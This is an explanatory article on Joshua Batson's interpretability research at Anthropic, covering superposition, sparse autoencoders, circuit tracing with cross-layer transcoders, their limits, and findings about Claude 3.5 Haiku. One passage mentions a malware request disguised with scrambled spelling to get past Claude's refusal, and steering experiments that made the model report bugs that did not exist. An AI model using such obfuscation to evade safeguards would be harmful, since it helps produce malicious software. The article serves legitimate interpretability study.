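# Joshua Batson on the "biology" of large language models and interpretability for AI safety

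## Who is Joshua Batson, and why does he compare language models to living things?

Joshua Batson is a mathematician and former computational biologist who works on interpretability at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that produces its behaviour. In 2025 he led Anthropic's work on "circuits", the chains of internal steps that connect a model's input to its output. He co-wrote several of the company's main interpretability papers and is one of the people who explain them in public, usually with a comparison to biology.

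Batson's comparison of language models to living things comes from his experience in biology. After a doctorate in mathematics at MIT, he worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research institute in San Francisco. He told Jacob Goldstein, host of the podcast What's Your Problem?, in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), that he spent seven years in biology "doing the computer parts", because his colleagues sent him back to his desk after he left bacteria in a fridge for two weeks. In March 2025 he was the corresponding author on the 27-author paper that gave the comparison its name, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. He also co-wrote Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a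 way to translate a model's internal numbers into English.

### Two results from before Anthropic

Batson did his best-known mathematics while at Yale College. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each edge can carry a weight, such as the capacity of a road. Large graphs require a lot of computation, so computer scientists look for a sparsifier, a graph on the same vertices that has far fewer edges but still behaves like the original.

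"Behaves like" needs a definition. Give every vertex $v$ a number $x_v$, and for every edge take the squared difference between its two ends, times the edge's weight. The sum over all edges is

$$x^T L_G x = \sum_{(u,v)} w_{uv}\,(x_u - x_v)^2,$$

where $L_G$ is a matrix, the Laplacian, that encodes the graph $G$. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, the sum is the total weight of the edges that run between the 0 group and the 1 group. A sparsifier that roughly preserves the sum for every choice of numbers therefore preserves every such division of the graph, and a good deal else.

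Batson, Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers*, proved that for every $d > 1$, every weighted graph $G$ with $n$ vertices contains a reweighted subgraph $H$ with at most $\lceil d(n-1) \rceil$ edges that keeps the sum within a fixed range. Whatever numbers the vertices carry, the sum for $H$ is never smaller than the sum for $G$, and it is larger by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d+1}{\sqrt d-1}\right)^2.$$

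A graph with 1,000 vertices and an edge between every pair has 499,500 edges. With $d = 25$, the theorem gives a graph with 24,975 edges, a twentieth as many, whose sums exceed the original's by a factor of at most 2.25. With $d = 100$, that limit falls to about 1.5. The title refers to Ramanujan graphs, which are excellent sparse substitutes for a graph with every possible edge. The theorem gives an approximation about as good for any graph, but uses twice as many edges.

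Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava had earlier sampled edges at random and needed a number proportional to $n \log n$. They conjectured that the logarithm could be removed. The proof that it can be removed adds one edge at a time and tracks the eigenvalues of the growing matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches space in each direction. Two barriers, one below the eigenvalues and one above, move forward by a fixed amount at each step. The hard part is showing that some edge, with some weight, always lets both barriers advance without any eigenvalue coming too close to either. After $dn$ steps, the ratio between the barriers is the factor in the theorem.

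This gave the first construction of its kind that did not depend on chance, but it was slow. *An SDP-Based Algorithm for Linear-Sized Spectral Sparsification* (2017) credits Lee and Sun with a version whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of edges. Spielman and Srivastava later worked with Adam Marcus to prove the Kadison–Singer conjecture, which dates from 1959 and has roots in quantum mechanics. Mathematicians informally thought of their result as a stronger form of the sparsifier theorem. *Linear-Sized Spectral Sparsifiers and the Kadison-Singer Problem* (Paschalidis and Zhuang, 2023) made the link exact by deriving linear-sized sparsifiers from that result.

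The second result comes from Batson's years at the Biohub. A microscope that works fast and in dim light produces grainy images. A neural network can learn to clean them, but the usual training method needs pairs of noisy and clean images of the same object, and often no clean image exists. Batson and Royer (2019) showed in *Noise2Self* how to train the network without clean images.

Their trick is to predict each pixel from the other pixels only. Cells have structure, so the surrounding pixels carry information about a pixel's true brightness. They carry no information about its random error, provided that the errors at different pixels are independent. The best available guess at the noisy value is then also the best available guess at the true one. In symbols, let $t$ be the true image, $z$ the noisy one, and $g$ a denoiser that never uses a pixel to predict itself. If the noise averages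 out to zero, the average squared errors (written $\mathbb{E}$) obey

$$\mathbb{E}\|g(z)-z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g(z)-t\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z-t\|^2.$$

The left side is the error against the noisy image, which anyone can compute. The first term on the right is the error against the true image, and computing it requires a clean image. The last term is the variance of the noise, which is the same for every denoiser, so the denoiser with the lowest error on the left also has the lowest true error. This would not hold without the rule against using a pixel to predict itself, because a denoiser that returned the noisy image unchanged would then score zero on the left.

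The same idea works outside images. Methods that measure gene activity in single cells capture only a few thousand of the hundreds of thousands of RNA molecules in each cell. Batson and Royer randomly split the captured molecules into two groups and predicted one group from the other. They used this to choose how much to smooth data from 2,730 bone marrow cells, and the smoothed data revealed a population of stem cells that was invisible in the raw counts. In images, the method loses some information because it predicts each hidden pixel without using that pixel's own value. Batson and Royer recovered part of the loss by mixing some of the noisy input back in, and *Blind2Unblind* (2022) changed the training procedure so that the network could use the complete noisy image.

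### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that extends a text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special character. Given "How can I", the model might add "assist" and then "you".

To choose the next token, the model first replaces each token in the text with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through layers of two alternating types. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the word "it" can come to reflect a noun several words earlier. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately and are made of neurons. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a stored weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on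 that text. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the top one, or chooses slightly randomly among the high scorers. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the whole calculation.

The network's weights start out random and are set by training, not written by programmers. During training, the network predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent slightly changes every weight in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The network develops any methods it has for grammar, arithmetic or rhyme through this process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says these methods "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

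The paragraphs above give a complete answer to the question of how a language model works. Batson gave a version of it to students in Stanford's CS25 course in 2025, in a lecture with the same title as the paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. He called the answer tautological. It consists entirely of arithmetic and doesn't help anyone work out what a model should or shouldn't be able to do.

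In Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast, Batson distinguishes explanation from interpretation. When the tennis player Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator might blame distraction or last week's injury. That is an explanation, which makes sense to listeners but need not be causally correct. Batson uses "interpretation" for the physical account: where she stepped, how her knee gave a little, and which muscle fibres contracted late because she hadn't eaten. Explainability research looks for explanations of an AI system, while interpretability research looks for interpretations. The distinction matters because a chatbot will produce a fluent explanation of its own answer whenever a user requests one, and fluency is no evidence that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer.

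He uses a medical example to explain why the second sort is worth the trouble. People chewed willow bark for headaches long before anyone knew why it worked. Once chemists had isolated the active compound, they could make it without the trees, and make related drugs too.

### "Grown, not built"

An engineer can step through ordinary software line by line because another engineer wrote it, but Batson usually describes language models as "grown, not built". In the Stanford lecture, he compared the architecture (the arrangement of layers) to a scaffold, the data to nutrients, and the training objective to the sun that a plant grows towards. Researchers have full access to the scaffold, but it is not very interesting by itself, and they don't see the growth happen.

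Batson's more exact claim is that interpretability is to neural networks as biology is to organisms. Evolution and gradient descent are both simple processes that produce complicated things. Batson argued that in both cases one can study how the finished product works. The history of biology supports this, since physiologists worked out the circulation of the blood two centuries before Darwin. Batson contrasted this approach with a series of papers on the "physics" of language models, which he said treat a model as a system that changes during training.

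Batson told Goldstein he chose the word "biology" because "that's what it feels like to do this work". His team switches off part of a model and checks what happens to the output, much as a biologist removes part of a virus and checks whether it still infects cells. Like organisms, models are "evolved and ad hoc", and they are redundant, so they often still work after random parts are knocked out. In January 2026 he made the same point to MIT Technology Review, calling the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. Futurism repeated the remark.

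An example from the Stanford lecture shows the untidiness he means. On 29 February 2024, someone asked Claude what day tomorrow would be. Claude answered 1 March, then denied that 2024 was a leap year, then correctly explained the leap-year rules and named 2028 as the next leap year after 2024. An engineer who had written a calendar program would not expect this mix of correct facts, sound reasoning and plain error, which looks more like the product of a process that kept whatever worked often enough.

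By August 2026 Batson had revised his view of where physics applies. In the abstract of Batson (2026), *Interpretability: From Art Towards Science*, a talk to mathematicians, he says physics suits a network before training, when its weights are random and the mathematics of random matrices describes it well. In his account, training makes the network biological, full of idiosyncrasies that reflect its data and accidents during training. He adds that "we lack a strong theory" of what in the data, the model and the optimisation gives rise to the structures his team finds. He offers the audience open problems and hopes the field will move from "artisanal" analysis of single mechanisms towards a science of how they emerge.

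That is a change of emphasis from the Stanford lecture, where part of the appeal was being free to study the product without a theory of its origin. In this respect, the comparison also makes interpretability look more advanced than it is, because biologists have natural selection and genetics to explain why a structure exists and help them guess its function. Interpretability researchers know every line of the training code but still cannot derive from it which structures will appear.

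In another respect, they are much better off than biologists, as Batson readily points out. They can read every number in the model's calculation, whereas no neuroscientist has a recording of every cell in a human brain. Batson told Goldstein that his team can also stop the calculation midway, switch one part off and see what changes. And since a model is a file, they can run the same text through it a thousand times with a single alteration each time, which is impossible with a living animal. Difficulty of measurement has shaped much of biology, but for these researchers the only difficulty is making sense of the numbers.

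Lindsey and colleagues suggest that "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, may be the basic units of a model, as cells are of a body, but they warn against taking this too literally. A cell has a membrane that marks its edge, while the definition of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

No critic seems to have published a direct attack on the metaphor, but Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the part about models being messy. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on reading neurons one by one. The evidence that convinced much of the field came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons anyone could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to weak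 tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general conclusion, which extends to most neurons in today's largest models, as a working hypothesis.

If that holds up, some of the apparent messiness came from the model being studied and the tools used to study it. The comparison to living things would be weaker but still partly apt, since a skeleton is easy to understand and is also a product of evolution. Batson's team began with the opposite experience. He showed the Stanford class a language-model neuron that was active on computer code, Chinese text, mathematics and a passage about Socrates and the hemlock, with no apparent connection between them. Because of neurons like that one, the team stopped looking for meaning in single neurons and started looking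 for it in combinations of them.

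## How does his team find concepts inside a model and trace how they combine?

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. A layer with $n$ neurons produces $n$ numbers, which together mark a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a concept can correspond to any direction in that space. Only $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$.

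Suppose concept $i$ has direction $d_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $f_i$. The layer's activations are then the sum $x=\sum_j f_j d_j$, and measuring how far $x$ points along $d_i$ gives

$$d_i\cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other concepts. The interference stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few concepts are present at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic's team built to test this, which had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. The network gave each neuron one feature and lost the rest when many features were present together, but began to overlap features when they were rare. When features overlap, each neuron takes part in many directions, so it looks incoherent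 on its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the separate features from their sum. Batson's team does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few features at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the pattern that switches feature $i$ on, $d_i$ is the direction it contributes, and $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

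$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could combine thousands of features for every token, and nobody could interpret the result.

Batson told his Stanford class that sparsity, the idea that a model probably isn't thinking of that many things at any given moment, was a guess taken from neuroscience. He called it "not necessarily a great prior". The team spent months on cleverer algorithms before finding that a plain one-layer autoencoder worked well and that scale mattered more. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

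The method also assumes that concepts add up linearly, as in the sum above. In a research note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the team publishes, the researchers wrote that they could adapt to concepts that need several dimensions instead of one, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear at all.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which Batson co-wrote, tested the method on a small one-layer model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The median neuron, by contrast, scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, which Cammarata says means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it wrote that the next main obstacle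 was "engineering rather than science".

The follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), fitted about 30 million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of Batson's favourites responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on the bridge's name in English and other languages, on photographs of it, and on a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin that doesn't mention the bridge, though the route crosses it. Another responds to small bugs in code, such as a division by zero, in many programming languages.

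A label based on examples could still be wrong, so the team also turns features up or down inside the model and watches the output. This gives much better evidence than a list of examples because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. When the team suppressed the bug feature, Claude carried on as if the faulty code were fine. When they turned it up on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. In 2024 Anthropic released a public demo called Golden Gate Claude, a version with the bridge feature turned up so far that it mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

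Batson still found the features unsatisfying because they didn't show how the model knows that a text is about the bridge or what it does with that information. He told the class that a feature dictionary for one layer is a cross-section that "just gives you the what".

### From features to circuits

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the technical companion to the biology paper, describes the team's method for connecting features. Batson was again the corresponding author. The aim is to diagram, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

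Autoencoder features are awkward for this purpose because each one mixes a great many neurons, and every neuron applies its own threshold. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had worked in 2024 on an alternative, the transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output. It imitates the layer's calculation instead of describing a snapshot of it. Anthropic's team had meanwhile developed the crosscoder, which uses one set of features for several layers at once. (Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models together, to find which features both have and which belong to only one.)

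The cross-layer transcoder combines these ideas. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Write $x^\ell$ for that vector at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ for the output of the layer's MLP. The transcoder computes

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{enc}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The vector $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, so features at layer 2 can contribute to the imitation of layer 10. Training minimises the total error $\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong features.

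Batson lets features skip layers because a calculation need not fit neatly into one layer. Consecutive layers are so alike that researchers have swapped their order without much damage. A simple rule such as "after this word, say that word" may be computed in the first layer and passed through all the others, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent it as one feature instead of dozens. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

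The team replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder, but the resulting replacement model only approximates the original. The team therefore makes two corrections for each prompt. It adds "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. It also freezes attention by recording how much each position in the text drew from each earlier position in the original model and treating those amounts as fixed. It does the same with the factors that rescale the vectors between layers. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, because the error nodes contain the difference by definition. The diagram therefore accounts for everything, including what nobody can interpret.

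Freezing also makes the arithmetic simple. Between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold, every remaining operation is linear. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the source's activation times the strength of the connection, and the target's input is the sum of all the influences that reach it. If, to invent some numbers, a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 of whatever total that feature receives. These influences are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs.

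Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The team ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting table of edges, then $N^2$ measures influence along two-step paths, $N^3$ along three-step paths, and the total is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I.$$

Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes that have little total influence on the output. They can usually remove nine nodes in ten this way, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

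Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In one prompt about an invented organisation, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined them into one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that was good enough. Grouping by hand depends heavily on judgement, and it makes the published diagrams much tidier than the graphs behind them.

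At this point the diagram is a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it, the team turns a group of features up or down in the original model and checks whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first think of Texas. The model might also derive Texas as a first step, or it might have seen so many similar sentences that it just repeats the ending.

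Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph connects Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by direct edges that bypass it. Dallas features feed Texas features, some of which respond to Texas politics and others to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". Features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital. The Texas features and this group together feed "say Austin".

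The team settled on the labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. Turning down the Dallas group weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Turning down "say a capital" made the model finish the sentence with something other than a capital.

Swapping features gives more convincing evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. If the model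 had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, it is hard to see why changing a separate Texas component would produce the correct capital for another place.

A student at the Stanford lecture asked whether simple word association would explain the answer just as well. Batson replied that Houston also appears near Dallas in the training data, yet the model doesn't output Houston, so it must be using "capital". But he conceded that the model also outputs Austin for the ungrammatical prompt "the capital of Dallas is", which he took as a sign that "capital" and "Dallas" close together may be enough. That test is inconclusive because the model could be passing through Texas there too, much as a helpful person would. The swaps show that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on it.

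### How much the graphs leave out

Without the error corrections, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by counting only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features.

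The corrected replacement can also match the original model's output without working the same way. The team compared how the two responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the directions of the responses were close (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Within the graphs, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. That is high enough to help find connections to test, but too low to justify trusting a connection without testing it. Some of the tests are also partly circular, because the team intervenes in a way that guarantees the effects match the graph up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

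Freezing attention leaves a bigger gap in what the graphs explain. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model found the right earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Further investigation turned up three features that seem to mark correct answers, but the team could only conjecture how attention uses them. Batson told the Stanford class that attention may well select the strategy that the MLP layers carry out, in which case "we would be totally blind" to the selection.

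Error nodes can also leave a behavior entirely unexplained. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal. Features can be too narrow as well. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

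Prompt length limits the method in practice. Anthropic estimated that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, whereas current models reason over thousands of words.

Batson told the Stanford class that the team can see "some non-trivial part of what's going on" on about 40% of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that about a quarter of prompts gave them satisfying insight. The two figures are compatible because satisfying insight is a stricter standard, but both are the team's own impressions, and the published cases come from the successes.

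### Tests by outsiders

Anyone can now use Anthropic's tools. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, builds and displays the graphs and lets users set features to any value. *The Residual Stream*, from the interpretability tools site Neuronpedia, lists ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, small open models from Meta and Google. Neuronpedia also published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies the method to ESM2, a model of protein sequences, and recovers 82 to 89% of the original model's performance.

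A harder test is to apply the method to a mechanism researchers already know. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that particular neurons do this by boosting years above the starting year and suppressing those below it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on the model. The transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's figure.

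The features it found looked relevant. Several were active just before the largest number in a sequence, and one even responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the two most clearly "greater-than" features promoted large years whatever the starting year was, so one could favour 62 after a start of 90. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire considered the exercise a validation that the method can find interesting structure, but also saw a hint that it may divide up the calculation differently from the model. The researchers had picked the features from a graph of a single prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch. Someone who read only that graph could easily have mistaken a collection of narrow rules for a general comparison.

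*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a cause of one kind of mismatch. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it applies to every intermediate feature, and a feature that can write directly to later layers may make the intermediate one unnecessary. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a similar case, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers and the cross-layer transcoder hid this interaction.

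In the Dallas example, a bias towards shortcuts makes the direct edge from Dallas to Austin less trustworthy. It gives no reason to doubt the Texas step, which appeared despite the bias and held up when the team intervened in the original model.

The most basic objection is that the second network may be unnecessary, as Cammarata's case for reading single neurons implies. In Cammarata's preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of these had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. Many combinations that look odd make sense given how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

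Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

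Support also came from inside Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two otherwise unrelated inputs. Facts are still spread over many neurons, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

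These results are hard to reconcile with Ameisen and colleagues' own comparison, in which features did substantially better than neurons on every measure. The difference may partly arise because the newer work judges neurons by their effects and sets weak activations aside more carefully. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total, and the biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 neurons per layer, whereas the Haiku transcoder used an average of 235 features per token but approximated its model much less closely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the findings apply to closed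 models with unpublished designs.

If Cammarata is right, much of the error in attribution graphs is avoidable, because neurons are parts of the model and don't have to be reconstructed. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that the rest of their method works with neurons in place of transcoder features. But attention would still be frozen, so a graph made of neurons still wouldn't explain how the model found "Sally".

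## What did these methods show about how Claude reaches its answers?

In the Stanford lecture, Batson contrasted his team's findings with three common beliefs about language models: that they only match patterns in their training data, that they use only shallow rules, and that they work one word at a time. He treated these beliefs as partly myth and partly outdated, but acknowledged that each is true in some philosophical sense. The findings come from the March 2025 biology paper by Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They call their cases "existence proofs", each showing that a mechanism operates on certain prompts.

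### Matching patterns in the training data

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku learns every language separately, as a model that only matched patterns might. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, to be completed with the opposite of "small". The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites, which respond to many languages, led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the sentence and selected "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features the team counted as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to survive pruning in all three graphs.

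The team then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Haiku gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only when the team set the features to about four times their normal strength, so it shows that the parts can be changed separately, but not that Haiku would combine them this way on its own.

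To see how common shared features are, the team ran paragraphs and their translations through the model. If $A$ is the set of features active on a paragraph and $B$ the set active on its translation, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and highest slightly past the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller 18-layer model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Batson takes this as a sign that generalisation grows with scale, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. English also has a special position, because the largeness features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

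A medical prompt gave a similar result for a concept that did not appear in the text. In the prompt, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and Haiku had to suggest another symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, on the path to that answer. When the team suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a disorder of the bile system. The symptoms in this case were textbook. In a less clear heart case, the team could not tell whether Haiku was weighing two diagnoses or just naming a symptom common to such patients.

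Haiku could still have seen these answers before. The opposite of "small" must appear many times in its training data, in all three languages. The shared features show that it doesn't store each sentence separately, but not that it can handle something new. Arithmetic provided better evidence of that.

### Shallow rules

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They labeled the features by plotting each one's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a lattice of dots.

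The graph shows the model splitting the problem into paths that run at the same time. One path looks up 6 + 9 in what amounts to a memorised addition table and finds that the answer ends in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Together they give 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough and the model doesn't need to carry a 1.

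Batson told the class that this kind of parallel work suits a network with a fixed number of layers. Adding 100 numbers one after another would take about 100 layers, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes only seven rounds.

The 6 + 9 feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 to 39 minutes. When an observation started at minute 6, the feature helped Haiku predict that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which published its first volume in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the team replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is hard to explain if Haiku was reciting a memorised date, which would not depend on addition.

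The findings fit the belief in shallow rules better than the belief in mere pattern matching. Each part of Haiku's addition method is shallow, either a small lookup table or a rough guess, but combining the parts makes the method accurate. Lindsey and colleagues call these parts heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a wider dispute over whether language models add by following an algorithm or by relying on a "bag of heuristics", and Haiku's method is closer to the second.

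Other models add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of models, whereas Haiku's graph has a separate path only for the last digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models writing a sum from left to right look ahead by one digit to decide whether to carry. That works for 147 + 291, where the tens column alone shows that the hundreds digit must go up, but not for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and the carry depends on the ones. The rule gives high accuracy on sums of two numbers but fails on sums of many. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which also studied sums of several numbers, found that models' internal representations of each digit varied with the carry from the column to its right. The two-path finding therefore covers only Haiku and short sums.

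Parallel paths can also compete, and one such competition affects whether Haiku makes things up. The team invented a person called Michael Batkin. Without chat formatting, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked about him in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph showed that features active in every chat feed into a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and Haiku answers "basketball".

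Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport apparently at random, once choosing chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced hesitant replies such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unknown-name features did not stop Haiku from answering about Jordan, and most effects needed unusually strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

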